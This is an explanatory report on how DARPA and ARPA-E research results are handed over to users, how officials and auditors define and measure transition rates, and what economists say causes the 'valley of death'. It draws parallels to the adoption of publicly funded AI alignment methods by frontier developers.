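# Technology transition and the valley of death for ARPA-funded research, and what they imply for publicly funded AI alignment methods

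## How ARPA agencies work and who takes over their results

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Department of Defense, and the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy, pay other organizations to attempt research with a high chance of failure. Neither agency is the main user of the results. A military service, a company or an investor has to take over a result and develop, buy or use it. This handover is called technology transition. Many technologies reach the working prototype stage and stop there for lack of money, demand or a decision. Officials and researchers call that stage the valley of death.

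Public money now also goes into AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. The few companies that train the most capable models are best placed to use this research. If handovers from DARPA and ARPA-E often fail, handovers from publicly funded alignment researchers to these companies may fail for similar reasons.

### The ARPA model

The US government created DARPA, the first ARPA agency, in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik. DARPA has stayed small. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), it had a little over 200 employees, about 100 of them program managers, and no laboratories of its own. It works mainly through contracts. In fiscal year 2020, companies did 62% of its research by value and universities 18%, while federal laboratories and nonprofit organizations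 did most of the rest.

Much of what people mean by the "DARPA model" concerns the program managers. They come from universities, companies and start-ups and stay for three to five years, so about a quarter of them leave each year. A program manager devises a program, picks the teams and stops projects that aren't making progress. The head of the technical office and the agency's director must agree, but consulting outside reviewers is optional. By contrast, an official at the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research across the sciences, usually inherits an existing program and funds proposals mainly by a review panel's ranking. In May 2026, Stephen Winchell, DARPA's director since 2025, described the test for a new DARPA program, as Zoldi reported in *Is Your Tech Vision Crazy Enough?*. A proposal must explain, without jargon, what the team wants to do. It must also explain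 how people do it today, what technical insight makes the new approach better, and which measurements would prove or disprove the idea.

DARPA's leadership also leaves it largely to program managers to find a future owner for their results. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) that managers received limited training for this part of the job.

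Programs last about as long as the managers' appointments. DARPA funds an idea for three to five years, long enough to find out whether it is feasible. The manager sets milestones before the work begins, and a team that falls behind can lose its money to a more promising one. Some programs end abruptly. The Congressional Research Service describes a "mechanical elephant" for transport in the jungles of Vietnam, which a DARPA director called a "damn fool" project and shut down before Congress could investigate it. Successful programs end too. DARPA's *Our Research*, a web page archived in 2016, says that the agency moves its resources to other priorities when a program concludes, and that the manager and support team typically move on and may no longer be available to answer questions. The people who know a result best may therefore be leaving just as someone else has to decide whether to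 take it over.

DARPA can follow a promising result with a second or third program. *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies*, a book on the agency, cites the policy scholars William Bonvillian and Richard Van Atta, who call such series "multigenerational programs". Winchell's example was an optical atomic clock, which needed four successive attempts before it was mature enough to pass to the private sector. DARPA's role eventually ends, however. The book notes that other parts of the Defense Department develop, maintain and improve current military systems. DARPA describes its programs as research to establish proof of concept, after which "transition partners" lead implementation and commercialization.

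DARPA's founders deliberately kept it apart from the research organizations of the military services so that it could back ideas no service had asked for. A service normally buys equipment to meet a formal requirement, which is a detailed statement of what the equipment must do. DARPA does not have to tie its projects to a requirement, so it may finish a prototype that meets no service's requirements.

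### Two agencies, two kinds of customer

Congress authorized ARPA-E in 2007, modeling it on DARPA, and the agency held its first open call for proposals in 2009. Its program directors have wide autonomy, its programs last about three years, and its teams work to strict milestones. It is much smaller than DARPA, and the gap is growing. Congress gave DARPA $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026, and the President has requested $5.039 billion for 2027. ARPA-E received $460 million for 2025 and $350 million for 2026, and the request for 2027 is about $200 million, according to the Department of Energy's budget justification, *Advanced Research Projects Agency*.

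An agency's customer matters more for transition than its size. DARPA's parent department equips the armed forces, so a DARPA result has a likely government buyer. The sale is never certain, and some of the best-known results, including the internet, found a huge market outside the military. ARPA-E has no such buyer because its parent, the Department of Energy, does not equip the country's power companies or car makers. A new battery spreads only if a manufacturer, a utility or an investor expects to gain from it.

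ARPA-E has organized itself around that problem. It employs technology-to-market advisers who work with research teams on a route to commercial use, and its milestones cover both technical and commercial progress. It also concluded that proof of concept was too early to stop funding some projects. Since 2019 its SCALEUP program has made further awards to teams it had already funded, whose technology works in principle but must still be demonstrated at a scale that investors take seriously. The Department of Energy lists private investors, state agencies and other federal programs as the sources of follow-on funding.

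### From an idea to a program of record

Defense officials rate a technology's maturity on a scale of nine technology readiness levels. At level 1, scientists have observed a basic principle. At level 3, an experiment has shown that the key function works, and at level 4, the components work together in a laboratory. At level 6, a prototype works in conditions close to those in the field. At level 9, the finished system has worked successfully in operation. The scale measures only technical maturity, so a sensor can reach level 6 even if nobody plans to buy it.

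The Department of Defense (given the secondary name Department of War by an executive order in September 2025) uses a separate set of codes to sort its research and development budget by type of work. For many years there were seven categories, coded 6.1 to 6.7. The department added an eighth, 6.8, for software pilot programs, in its budget request for 2021. Officials call the first three categories the science and technology budget. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) puts these three at $18.9 billion in fiscal year 2025, or 13% of the main research and development accounts. Category 6.7 alone, which covers upgrades to equipment already in the field or cleared for full production, came to $51.8 billion.

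Nearly all of DARPA's money is in the first three budget categories. In fiscal year 2021, 15% was for basic research, 39% for applied research and 44% for advanced technology development. GAO's *Defense Technology Development* (2013) says that transition has no precise definition but generally happens when advanced technology development ends and product development begins, which in budget terms is between 6.3 and 6.4. Research officials manage the work up to that point, and acquisition officials, who develop and buy equipment, manage it afterward.

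An imaginary sensor that detects small drones by their sound serves as an example. The table's readiness levels are approximate because the two numbering systems do not match exactly.

| Budget category | What happens to the sensor | Readiness level | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 Basic research | A university physicist finds a material that responds to very faint sounds | 1–2 | DARPA or a service's research office |
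| 6.2 Applied research | A team builds a bench device that picks out drone motors from other noise | 3–4 | DARPA |
| 6.3 Advanced technology development | A company builds a prototype and tries it against real drones at a test range | 5–6 | DARPA |
| 6.4 Advanced component development and prototypes | Engineers make a version that survives rain, dust and rough handling | 6–7 | The Army |
| 6.5 System development and demonstration | The company completes the design, and the Army tests it before buying | 7–8 | The Army |
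| Procurement (outside the research budget) | A factory produces the sensor, and soldiers start to use it | 8–9 | The Army |
| 6.7 Operational system development | Engineers improve the sensors already in the field | 9 | The Army |

Category 6.6, which pays for management and support, has no step of its own in this story.

The payer changes between the third row and the fourth, and the defense budget process makes that change hard to time. The process has four steps: leaders set priorities; each organization proposes projects and their costs in a program objective memorandum; the proposals go into the President's budget, on which Congress votes; and the organizations spend what Congress has granted. GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026) reports that almost two years pass between proposal and funding. Suppose the DARPA program lasts four years and the successful range test comes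 at the end. For the Army to pay from the start of year five, an Army office has to propose the sensor around the end of year two, when it is still a device on a bench. If the office waits for the range test, the company may need other money to keep its engineers together for close to two years.

The safest place for the sensor is a program of record, an acquisition program with its own approved line in the budget. That line extends beyond a single year because the department's resource plan covers the current budget year and the next four, as AcqNotes' *Future Years Defense Program (FYDP)* explains. Congress still has to vote the money each year, but the sensor has an official in charge, a schedule and a place in the Army's plans. The Army can also add the sensor to an existing program of record, such as an air-defense vehicle, but only if the vehicle program's manager wants it. Or a unit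 in the field can take the sensor directly. If none of this happens, the prototype goes unused.

The under secretary of defense for research and engineering oversees DARPA and reviews the services' proposals, but GAO found that this official has limited influence over the services' budgets because the office has no legal power to certify them. GAO suggested that Congress consider granting that power. For now, the under secretary can recommend the sensor to the Army but cannot make the Army budget for it.

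### Alignment methods and the making of a frontier model

An alignment method is a technique meant to make an AI system act as its developers and users intend, or to show whether it does. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Other methods examine a model without changing it. For instance, researchers may search a model's internal activity for signs that its answer conflicts with information it holds. Much of this research can start on small models or on models that anyone can download. Production use is a further step, in which a method is used to train or run a model that people outside the laboratory rely on. For the most capable general-purpose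 models, this step takes place inside frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Such a company makes a model in roughly four stages, and a safety technique can enter at each of them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, and the developer can filter out dangerous material, such as instructions for making weapons. Post-training then shapes the model's behavior with examples of good answers, ratings from people or other models, and tasks that a computer can mark automatically. Reinforcement learning from human feedback and many other methods for changing a model's behavior belong to this stage. Next, the developer, sometimes with outside testers, looks for dangerous abilities and for bad behavior such as deception. Methods that measure alignment are useful here because the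 findings can delay a release or send the model back for more training. After release, the developer can still add filters and monitoring software to detect misuse or actions the user did not ask for. The developer's own staff control all four stages. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, outsiders can keep training their own copies, but this does not change the version the company runs for its customers.

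DARPA stands outside this process. Zoldi reports that Winchell said in 2026 that the agency works on what commercial AI cannot or will not do, and is not trying to compete with the companies that build frontier models. One of his examples was using formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving how software will behave, to verify the behavior of models. Such a technique might succeed on a small model at a university and still need a developer's consent before anyone could apply it to the next large one. Whether a result reaches an Army officer drafting a budget proposal, an investor looking at a battery or a manager in charge of a training run, the same question applies of who must approve it before it is used.

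## What counts as a transition and how often it happens

The US Department of Defense has no single figure for how often its research results are adopted. Since 2013 its offices have reported rates of 56% to 87% for individual programs, while auditors could not work out a reliable rate for DARPA. Much of the confusion arises because officials use the word "transition" for several different events.

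### What the word means

A handover counts as a transition only if the receiving organization commits something of its own, such as money, staff or a place in its plans.

The imaginary drone sensor from the previous section shows how transition differs from the events around it. If the prototype identifies drones at the test range, it is a technical success, whether or not anybody wants it. If DARPA then pays the same company to improve the sensor, that is another research contract, not a transition. The sensor transitions when the Army takes it into an air-defense program, though soldiers may not see one for years. First use comes when a unit takes the sensor on an operation. Lasting use means the Army keeps paying for training, repairs and replacements. Commercialization means selling the sensor on the open market, for example to airports, and can happen with or without a military purchase.

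The same distinctions apply to alignment methods. A developer's researchers may test an outside method and write a paper about it without the developer ever using it in production.

Definitions of transition vary among defense officials. In its 2015 audit of DARPA, GAO described transition as the movement of new technologies from research to military users, including acquisition programs and troops in the field. The Pentagon's research and engineering office uses a narrower definition for its own prototyping programs, GAO reported in 2026. It requires a prototype to pass to a military department's program of record. The office records "no transition" if a prototype misses its technical objectives or fails to inform a military program. A prototype that works and changes the Army's plans, but never enters a program of record, therefore counts as neither a transition nor "no transition."

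In August 2022, three under secretaries of defense signed a memorandum that widened the meaning of "transition". Until then, a senior official told GAO, people had generally used the word only for putting a technology into an acquisition program, which made transitions hard to track. The Department of Defense's *Transition Tracking Action Group (TTAG) Charter*, which contains the new wording, first defines transition strictly, as the use of technology in military systems in the quantity and quality that troops need for their missions. It then lists four looser routes: a technology can become part of a military capability, reach the field as a new capability, pass into use in industry, or pass to another government agency. The first route includes a "follow-on technology maturation program", which means more development work. An official could therefore count a Navy laboratory's decision to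 keep working on a device as a transition, even if sailors did not yet have enough working devices to meet the strict definition.

### Ten projects, three rates

Suppose a military research office has finished ten projects. The table shows which count as transitions under each of three definitions. The first is broad and accepts any of the four routes in the 2022 memorandum. The second requires a program of record, and the third requires regular use by the armed forces today.

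| Project | What happened next | Broad | Program of record | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar part | Joined a ship's program of record and is now at sea | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radio software | Joined a program of record and now runs on Army radios | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vehicle battery | Joined a program of record that is still in development | Yes | Yes | No |
| Missile seeker | Joined a program of record that Congress later canceled | Yes | Yes | No |
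| Medical kit | Went straight to units in the field, which still use it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Camera | A company sells it to civilian customers only | Yes | No | No |
| Hull coating | A Navy laboratory took it over for more development | Yes | No | No |
| Forecasting tool | A civilian weather agency uses it | Yes | No | No |
| Drone sensor | The prototype worked, but nobody took it over | No | No | No |
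| Engine | The prototype failed its tests | No | No | No |
| **Rate** | | **80%** | **40%** | **30%** |

The office could truthfully report any of the three rates. It could also advertise a technical success rate of 90%, since only the engine failed. The two narrower definitions do not cover the same set of projects. The medical kit has users but never had a program of record, while the battery and the seeker entered programs of record but have no users.

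The rates also depend on which projects the office includes in the denominator. If it leaves out the engine because it produced nothing to hand over, the three rates rise to 89%, 44% and 33%.

### Three paths out of DARPA

The most detailed count of DARPA's transitions is 25 years old. Richardson, Larriva and Tennyson (2001), in *Transitioning DARPA Technology*, looked for every transition in the agency's first forty years. They worked at the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, and DARPA paid for the study. They counted a product once it was part of a fielded military system, or of a major system still in development, if DARPA had played a substantial role in starting the work, advancing it or finding a military application. They did not try to divide the credit among contributors.

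They then sorted the products by who paid for the next stage. About 60% of those from the 1990s went directly from DARPA to a service's acquisition organization, which took over the funding. The Javelin anti-tank missile, which the Army began to field in 1994, took this path from a DARPA concept called Tank Breaker. DARPA's contractors often did the selling on this path but put in little or no money of their own.

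Another 30% went through industry. A company spent substantial sums of its own on the product, often because it also saw a civilian market, and then sold it to a military service. On average, these products were more mature when they left DARPA, and the researchers rated their impact highest.

The remaining 10% went to a service's research organization, which developed them further with its own research money and then passed them to the acquisition side. This group had the lowest average impact. Richardson and colleagues counted these products as transitions only after the second handover, though under the 2022 memorandum an official could count them after the first.

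The study lists 124 unclassified transitions over the forty years, about 50 of them in the 1990s, and leaves out an estimated 20 classified ones. It gives the long-run pace as 1.6 a year, but 124 in forty years is about three a year. No success rate can be calculated from these totals because the researchers did not know how many programs DARPA had run.

Richardson and colleagues followed 18 initiatives that DARPA began in fiscal year 1991, and 12 of them (67%) led to a transition. An earlier study of commercial product development suggested that 18% to 25% was a reasonable rate to expect from projects at a similar stage, so DARPA appeared to be doing very well.

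The researchers had doubts about the 67% transition rate. Half of the 18 initiatives were either designed to insert a technology into military systems or run by consortia in which companies shared the costs. Seven of those nine transitioned, compared with five of the other nine. The researchers had also searched unusually hard. Their earlier list of transitions from the 1990s, compiled from documents and interviews, included only half of the products they found by following the 1991 initiatives. If 1991 was typical, the earlier list misses about half of the decade's transitions.

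Such gaps arise because many DARPA products are hard to trace. Of the 50 products from the 1990s, 37 were components, subsystems or technologies inside something larger. By the time a DARPA component reaches the field, it may have passed through several companies and no longer be associated with the agency, and the program manager who would remember it has usually left.

Richardson and colleagues also rated each product's impact on a three-point scale. "Significant" meant only that the product had transitioned, "very significant" meant widespread or important use, and "disruptive" meant that the product had dramatically changed how a service operates. They rated 30% of products from DARPA's whole history as significant, 65% as very significant and 5% as disruptive. The six disruptive products were the internet, stealth, phased-array radar, the computer workstation, a long-range Army rocket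 and a network of combat simulators.

No product from the 1990s received the top grade. The researchers said DARPA may have moved toward nearer-term work, or it may take time to see that a product is disruptive. They called the ratings subjective and would have liked a panel of current and former DARPA managers to improve them. The scale also has no grade for a product that reached a service but turned out to be of little use.

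The 1991 initiatives had a high transition rate, but eight of their twelve products received the lowest impact grade, a larger share than for the decade as a whole. The researchers suspected that these initiatives were less risky than usual. A funder can raise its transition rate by choosing safer projects, but that would defeat the purpose of an agency like DARPA.

### What the auditors found

GAO's audits supply most of the later figures, but the test of success changes from one audit to another.

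| Source | Projects | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richardson and colleagues | 18 DARPA initiatives begun in 1991 | Part of a fielded system or a major one in development | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| GAO, 2013 | Military programs set up to speed transition | Each program's own definition | 56% to 86% |
| GAO, 2013 | 155 Navy products delivered to acquisition programs, 2006–2011 | Deployment to the fleet | 21%, with 35% undecided |
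| GAO, 2015 | 150 DARPA programs completed in 2010–2014 | DARPA's inconsistent definitions | No reliable rate |
| GAO, 2026 | Pentagon prototyping projects, 2023 | Transfer to a program of record | 42 of 50 (84%) |
| GAO, 2026 | Pentagon prototyping projects, 2024 | Transfer to a program of record | 11 of 14 (79%) |

The most important gap is the lack of a transition rate for DARPA. GAO concluded in 2015 that DARPA had achieved some successes, and it identified four factors behind success in a sample of ten programs. But DARPA defined and assessed outcomes too inconsistently for GAO to report a rate for all 150 programs. GAO looked only at programs that DARPA had completed successfully, so even a reliable rate would have left out those DARPA stopped early.

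An inconsistent definition of transition can lead two agencies to classify the same program differently. According to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015), DARPA counted a program to keep algae and barnacles off ships' hulls as a transition because the work had moved to "follow-on development", while GAO counted it as a nontransition because its funding had ended.

GAO recommended that DARPA regularly assess its programs' transition strategies. The Department of Defense declined to require more than DARPA was already doing, and replied that a DARPA office tracked the programs' final transition status. GAO later closed the recommendation as not implemented.

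The 2013 audit covered 20 programs elsewhere in the department whose purpose was to move technology to users. The programs reported an average transition rate above 70%. They had an easier task than DARPA, since most chose fairly mature technologies that some user already wanted. Their figures were also self-reported and covered different periods.

The programs' definitions of transition varied widely. Of the 545 technologies reported as transitioned in 2010–2012, GAO lists 348 as going to acquisition programs, 76 straight to the field and 121 elsewhere, such as to test centers, other research organizations or industry. At SwampWorks and Experimentation, a Navy program for high-risk ideas, 43 of 56 transitions were in this last group. Its officials considered a project successful if it showed that a risky technology was feasible enough for others in the Navy to develop.

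A stricter test can produce a lower transition rate for similar work. All three military departments run programs to improve how weapons are manufactured. The Army's program reported a transition rate of 79%, the Air Force's 70% to 80%, and the Navy's 57%. The Navy counted a project only if the manufacturer used the new process, which happened in only some of the projects that passed to a program office or user. A joint demonstration program used a looser test, giving a project its top rating, "successful transition", as soon as an acquisition program had scheduled money for it.

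Few programs tracked what happened to their technologies after the handover. The Navy was an exception, because a review board followed completed projects from its largest transition program, Future Naval Capabilities. The program reported a transition rate of 86%, but of the 155 products in the table, about 33 had reached the fleet, 68 had failed to deploy and 54 were still with acquisition programs. About one in three of the products with a known outcome had therefore reached the fleet. The final share of all 155 could be anywhere from 21% to 56%, depending on what became of the 54. These figures come from a single Navy program, but they are the clearest evidence in the audits that many technologies are not deployed even after a successful handover.

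GAO asked the department to make all its transition programs track long-term results. According to GAO, the department replied that tracking hundreds of projects would take too much time and labor, and that it would keep collecting results anecdotally. GAO closed this recommendation too. In 2013, the managers of a new fund for small companies' technologies were still deciding how to measure its transitions. By May 2015, Congress had given the fund more than $1.3 billion, according to GAO's *DOD Rapid Innovation Program* (2015), and GAO was still calling for better measures.

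The figures GAO published in February 2026 look better but are narrower in scope. They cover three prototyping programs run by the Pentagon's research and engineering office, not by DARPA, and rely on the Pentagon's own data. In one of the three, the military departments typically pay at least half of a project's cost, so a possible customer has money at stake from the start, while a DARPA manager often starts without a possible customer.

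The fall from 84% to 79% also does not show that performance got worse. The program with the most projects in 2023, which transitioned 19 of 23, has no result for 2024 because its projects were still running. Without it, the 2023 rate is 23 of 27, or 85%. The 2024 rate covers only 14 projects, so one different outcome would change it by seven percentage points.

In February 2024, on the deputy secretary's orders, the Department of Defense set up the Transition Tracking Action Group to follow technologies from basic research to the field. The department acknowledges in the group's charter that its existing data systems cannot track the outcomes of technology transition. The group plans to attach lasting identifiers to records so that analysts can connect a research project with a later purchase. That work was still under way in August 2025.

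According to GAO, an official in the research and engineering office estimated that its data collection captures only 70% to 80% of the military departments' current technology projects. Air Force officials disputed that the services were to blame and said that the office receives more data than it can analyze. Missing projects can change a transition rate considerably. If the data cover 75 of 100 projects and show 60 transitions, the reported rate is 80%. The true rate would be 60% if none of the 25 missing projects transitioned and 85% if all of them did. The official's estimate concerns the department's wider data collection, so it does not mean that the list of 50 prototyping projects is incomplete.

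### Hard cases

Some programs fail, but later programs pursue the same idea. DARPA's optical atomic clock, for instance, took four attempts. An auditor could count each attempt separately and record one success in four, or treat them as one line of research and record one success with no failures. Either method is defensible if the auditor applies it to every project.

Transfers of ideas and people are harder to count than transfers of devices. A transition occurs when an identifiable result changes hands, such as when a company takes over a design, test data or software from a failed program. An engineer who learns from the failure and builds something different ten years later may benefit the public just as much, but this is not a transition because no result changed hands. Including such cases would eventually make almost any program count as a success. The Navy's review board has a sensible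 compromise. When a product is not deployed, the board notes other benefits, such as use in later research, without changing its verdict on deployment.

Slow adoption also makes transition rates hard to measure. DARPA's researchers linked the first four computers of what became the internet in 1969, and mass commercial use came decades later. An auditor five years after that first link would have found a useful research network and no sign of its eventual importance. Less famous technologies can be slow too. By 2001 DARPA had worked for more than 15 years on high-temperature superconducting materials, which carry current without resistance when cooled. A fair transition rate therefore needs a time limit, such as "within five years of the program's end", and a separate category for projects still in development. Richardson and colleagues allowed for unfinished projects when they followed the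 1991 initiatives.

Sometimes a service takes over a technology and then cancels it. The missile seeker in the invented example transitioned, because a program of record accepted it, but it never reached lasting use. The program to protect ships' hulls is less clear. It transitioned before it stopped only if another organization had committed its own money to the follow-on development. An agency could avoid reducing such cases to a yes or a no by recording the date of the handover, the money the new owner committed and the technology's status some years later.

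## What the valley of death is and what causes it

A transition rate shows what share of technologies found a new owner, but not why the rest didn't. People in science policy and defense often say the rest fell into the valley of death. The phrase covers at least three problems: nobody will pay to finish the technology, the organization that could use it has too little to gain, or the people who want it don't control the decision. Some technologies also fail to find a new owner because they aren't good enough.

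### Where the term comes from

The phrase was already familiar in the mid-1990s, when Frank, Sink, Mynatt and colleagues (1996) used it in *Surviving the "Valley of Death"* as a known name for the funding gap in new technology. In their comparison of two industries, drug companies had paid for development with their own profits and with venture capital, which professional investors put into young companies in return for part ownership. Companies with new environmental technology had made much less use of either source.

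The phrase "valley of death" appeared in a September 1998 report on national science policy by the House Committee on Science. The report's chapter *The Private Sector's Role in the Scientific Enterprise* describes a gap between the basic research the government funds and the applied research and development companies fund. The committee thought the gap had always existed but was growing. Global competition and impatient shareholders were pushing companies toward research that would pay off soon, while limited federal budgets kept the government focused on basic research.

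The committee opposed filling the valley with federal money. It argued that this would take funds from basic research and that the valley was too large for the government to fill. It also thought the market was the best judge of new technologies. It preferred to make the tax credit for research permanent, help small companies raise capital and encourage partnerships between universities and industry. Vernon Ehlers, a physicist and congressman who helped write the report, later drew the valley as a dip between two peaks, and many authors have since reprinted his drawing.

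Branscomb and Auerswald (2002), in *Between Invention and Innovation*, tried to measure how much funding goes to projects in the valley and who provides it. They defined an invention as a commercially promising idea, based on new science or technology, that its owner can protect, and an innovation as the successful entry of a resulting product into a market. The difficult step comes between the two, when a team has shown that a device works but does not yet know what the product will cost to make or exactly who will buy it. Without that knowledge, the team has no business plan for an investor to judge.

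Branscomb and Auerswald held three workshops, commissioned interviews with 31 companies and eight venture capital firms, and collected financial data. They estimated that between $5 billion and $37 billion of the $266 billion that the United States spent on research and development in 1998 went to this step. The range is wide because companies don't report this spending separately and the estimate depends on how strictly one defines the step. Most of the money came from large companies, the federal government (about 30%) and angel investors, who are wealthy people investing their own money. Venture capital firms contributed little because they preferred companies with more developed products.

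Entrepreneurs consistently reported trouble raising sums between $200,000 and $2 million. Yet in early 2002 venture capital funds had about $75 billion in uninvested commitments. Branscomb and Auerswald concluded that information was often scarcer than money. An engineer knows what is technically feasible and an investor knows how to bring a product to market, but neither can easily check the other's claims, and few people can judge both. An entrepreneur turned down for this reason will see only a lack of funding. Two of the three workshops took place in early 2001, before venture investment fell sharply, so the participants may have underestimated the shortage of money.

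Branscomb and Auerswald also disliked the metaphor, because a valley of death suggests barren ground. They proposed a "Darwinian Sea" instead, in which ideas and companies compete to survive and some technologies may lose because others are better.

### Whether the market fails at this stage

Federal money was at stake in these arguments. The Advanced Technology Program, a federal program that helped companies pay for risky research, sponsored Branscomb and Auerswald's study. *Repositioning the Advanced Technology Program*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that supporters said the program filled a critical gap, while critics called it corporate welfare. The supporters' argument held only if private investors were turning down projects that society should want.

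The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that private companies would do too little research, because research is risky and the company that pays for it cannot capture all the benefits. But Arrow expected this problem to be worst for basic research, so his argument does not explain why funding is especially hard to find in the middle, between basic research and a commercial product.

Ford, Koutsky and Spiwak (2007), in *A Valley of Death in the Innovation Sequence*, built an economic model to explain the dip. They divided innovation into basic research, a middle stage that tests whether a product is feasible, and commercial production. Each stage has a cost, I, which here includes the return that investors demand, and a chance of success, P. The product earns its owner a value V only at the end. An investor who looks ahead will start the project only if:

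V > I₃/P₃ + I₂/(P₂ × P₃) + I₁/(P₁ × P₂ × P₃)

Each cost is divided by the chance that the project will succeed from that stage onward, because the investor has to pay for the failures too. Once a stage is over, its cost drops out of the sum.

An example with invented numbers shows how a valley appears. Suppose production costs $40 million with an 80% chance of success, the middle stage costs $16 million with a 50% chance, and basic research costs $2 million with a 25% chance. The three terms are then $50 million, $40 million and $20 million, so a private investor will start only if the product is worth more than $110 million. If the government pays for the basic research and it succeeds, the threshold for continuing falls to $90 million. Investors will then fund the middle stage of a product worth $100 million, though they wouldn't have funded its basic research. If the product is worth only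 $80 million, no investor will continue and the project will stop after basic research.

The $80 million product falls into the valley because its first funder ignored what later investors would want. If investors paid for every stage, they would foresee the problem and never start. Ford and colleagues therefore concluded that a valley appears only when somebody funds early research without regard to later profits. Governments are the main example. *A Valley of Death in the innovation sequence* (Beard, Ford and colleagues, 2009), a journal version of the work, repeats the conclusion.

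Ford and colleagues also simulated 1,000 made-up projects. A "planner" in the table funds every project whose expected benefit to society exceeds its expected cost.

| Who decides | Basic research funded | Middle stage funded | Production funded | Innovations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planner at every stage | 834 | 164 | 72 | 53 |
| Private investors at every stage | 342 | 81 | 38 | 27 |
| Private investors, with extra risk in the middle | 327 | 78 | 36 | 25 |
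| A public funder for basic research, then private investors | 834 | 118 | 52 | 38 |

Public funding creates a valley, but extra risk in the middle stage does not, because investors respond to that risk by starting fewer projects. Of the 164 worthwhile projects that succeed in basic research, investors continue 118 (72%) and the other 46 stop. Even so, public funding raises the number of innovations from 27 to 38. (The paper's prose gives 38 to 52, which are the numbers of projects that reach production.) A valley can therefore be a side effect of a beneficial policy. ARPA agencies exist to start work that companies would not, so some of their projects are likely to stop when private investors decide whether to continue them.

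The model proves less than the paper's firm wording suggests. It assumes that everyone agrees on a project's value and chance of success, but Branscomb and Auerswald found that engineers and investors often can't assess each other's claims. Ford and colleagues partly address this problem in a second model, in which investors charge more for projects far from their own expertise. In that model, public research money can deepen the valley by changing where investors choose to specialize.

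Other researchers doubt that the middle stage is special. A 2014 doctoral dissertation, *A Policy Framed Analysis of the Valley of Death in U.S. University Technology Transfer*, was meant to confirm the valley for university inventions but found a funding difference at every stage of development. It concluded that most inventions fail because their economic prospects are poor, and questioned the policy of moving federal grants toward applied work. *Crossing the Valley of Death* (2017), a survey of European projects in very small-scale manufacturing, did report a valley. But it also reported that the new technology often had no direct link to market demand, which is close to the dissertation's explanation.

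There is good evidence that many projects stop between the laboratory and the market, but much weaker evidence that a distinct market failure stops them, and nobody in this debate had the data to settle the question. Branscomb and Auerswald said that a funding gap in the economist's sense, meaning less funding than would be best for society, would be "extremely difficult to establish empirically". A researcher would need to know the supply of money for this stage, the demand for it and the social benefit of each project. Hartley and Medlock, economists at Rice University, found few attempts even to model the problem formally in energy.

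### Funding, demand and authority

In defense, "valley of death" has a broader meaning. Magnuson's *A More Nuanced Look at the 'Valley of Death'* describes it as a period when good ideas for military technology die "for bureaucratic reasons, or lack of funding". These are separate problems, and a third is that the intended user may not gain enough from the technology to want it.

In a funding gap, nobody pays for the next stage of a technology that somebody would use if it were finished. For example, airports might be eager to buy the imaginary drone sensor from the earlier sections, while its maker can't raise the money to make it weatherproof. Investors can have sound reasons to refuse. Ford and colleagues cite a Department of Energy guide from 2000 that told inventors to expect venture capitalists to want ten times their money back within five years, or about 60% a year. Branscomb and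 Auerswald estimate that it takes up to ten years to get from invention to innovation. To an investor who wants a 60% annual return, $100 million in ten years is worth only about $1 million today.

A company can also cause its own funding gap. *Investigating the Valley of Death and Dynamics of Deep Tech Commercialization* (2025) models a firm that keeps spending on its technology when it should be turning to the business side. The firm never convinces venture capitalists to invest, so it runs out of money.

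In a demand gap, the adopting organization gains too little from the technology to want it, even when it works and society would benefit. At one of Branscomb and Auerswald's workshops, the consultant Gerald Adolph gave the example of a stain-resistant fiber. The fiber company can charge well for the improvement in carpets, because only the carpet maker stands between it and the shops. It will struggle to do so in clothing, where the fiber works equally well but three to five businesses stand between the company and the person who cares about stains. The problem is worse when the benefit goes to people who aren't customers, as with cleaner air or an alignment method that mainly protects the public.

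In an authority gap, the people who want a technology cannot make the holder of the budget adopt it. For example, the under secretary for research and engineering may want a technology but cannot make the Army spend its budget on it. Similarly, Branscomb and Auerswald report that employees with ideas outside their firm's main business face much the same financial obstacles as founders of new companies, even when the firm is rich. This is an authority gap if the firm as a whole would gain from the idea, and a demand gap if it would not.

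In Ford and colleagues' model, a single entrepreneur decides at every stage, so there is no authority gap. Economists' work on the valley is therefore more useful for understanding money and demand than disputes inside a government department or a large company.

### When an organization adopts a technology

A simple condition helps to separate these causes. An organization will adopt a technology if:

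p × b > c + d

Here p is the organization's estimate of the chance that the technology will work for it, and b is the organization's benefit if it does. The cost of finishing the technology and integrating it is c, and the loss from displacing what the organization already has is d. Society's total benefit, B, may be far larger than b, but it does not appear in the condition because the organization doesn't receive it.

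This is Ford and colleagues' rule for the final stage, rearranged and with d added. We need d because new technology often competes with something the adopter already sells or uses. Branscomb and Auerswald found that companies spend heavily on improving their main products but tend to avoid innovations that threaten an existing line of business.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company that sells radar to airports is considering taking over the drone sensor. Finishing the sensor would cost $15 million, and the company would lose $10 million in radar profits, so c + d is $25 million. If the sensor works, the company will gain $80 million. After only a laboratory demonstration, the company estimates a 0.2 chance that the sensor will work. The expected benefit is $16 million, which is less than $25 million, so the company declines. After a successful trial at an airport, it raises its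 estimate to 0.4. The expected benefit is now $32 million, so the company adopts the sensor.

The table adds some variations, with money in millions of dollars.

| Situation | p | b | p × b | c + d | Adopts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory evidence only | 0.2 | 80 | 16 | 25 | No |
| Successful airport trial | 0.4 | 80 | 32 | 25 | Yes |
| Successful trial, smaller benefit | 0.4 | 50 | 20 | 25 | No |
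| The same, with a $6 million subsidy | 0.4 | 50 | 20 | 19 | Yes |
| The same, with a $15 million payment if the sensor works | 0.4 | 65 | 26 | 25 | Yes |
| Certain to work, very small benefit | 1.0 | 20 | 20 | 25 | No |

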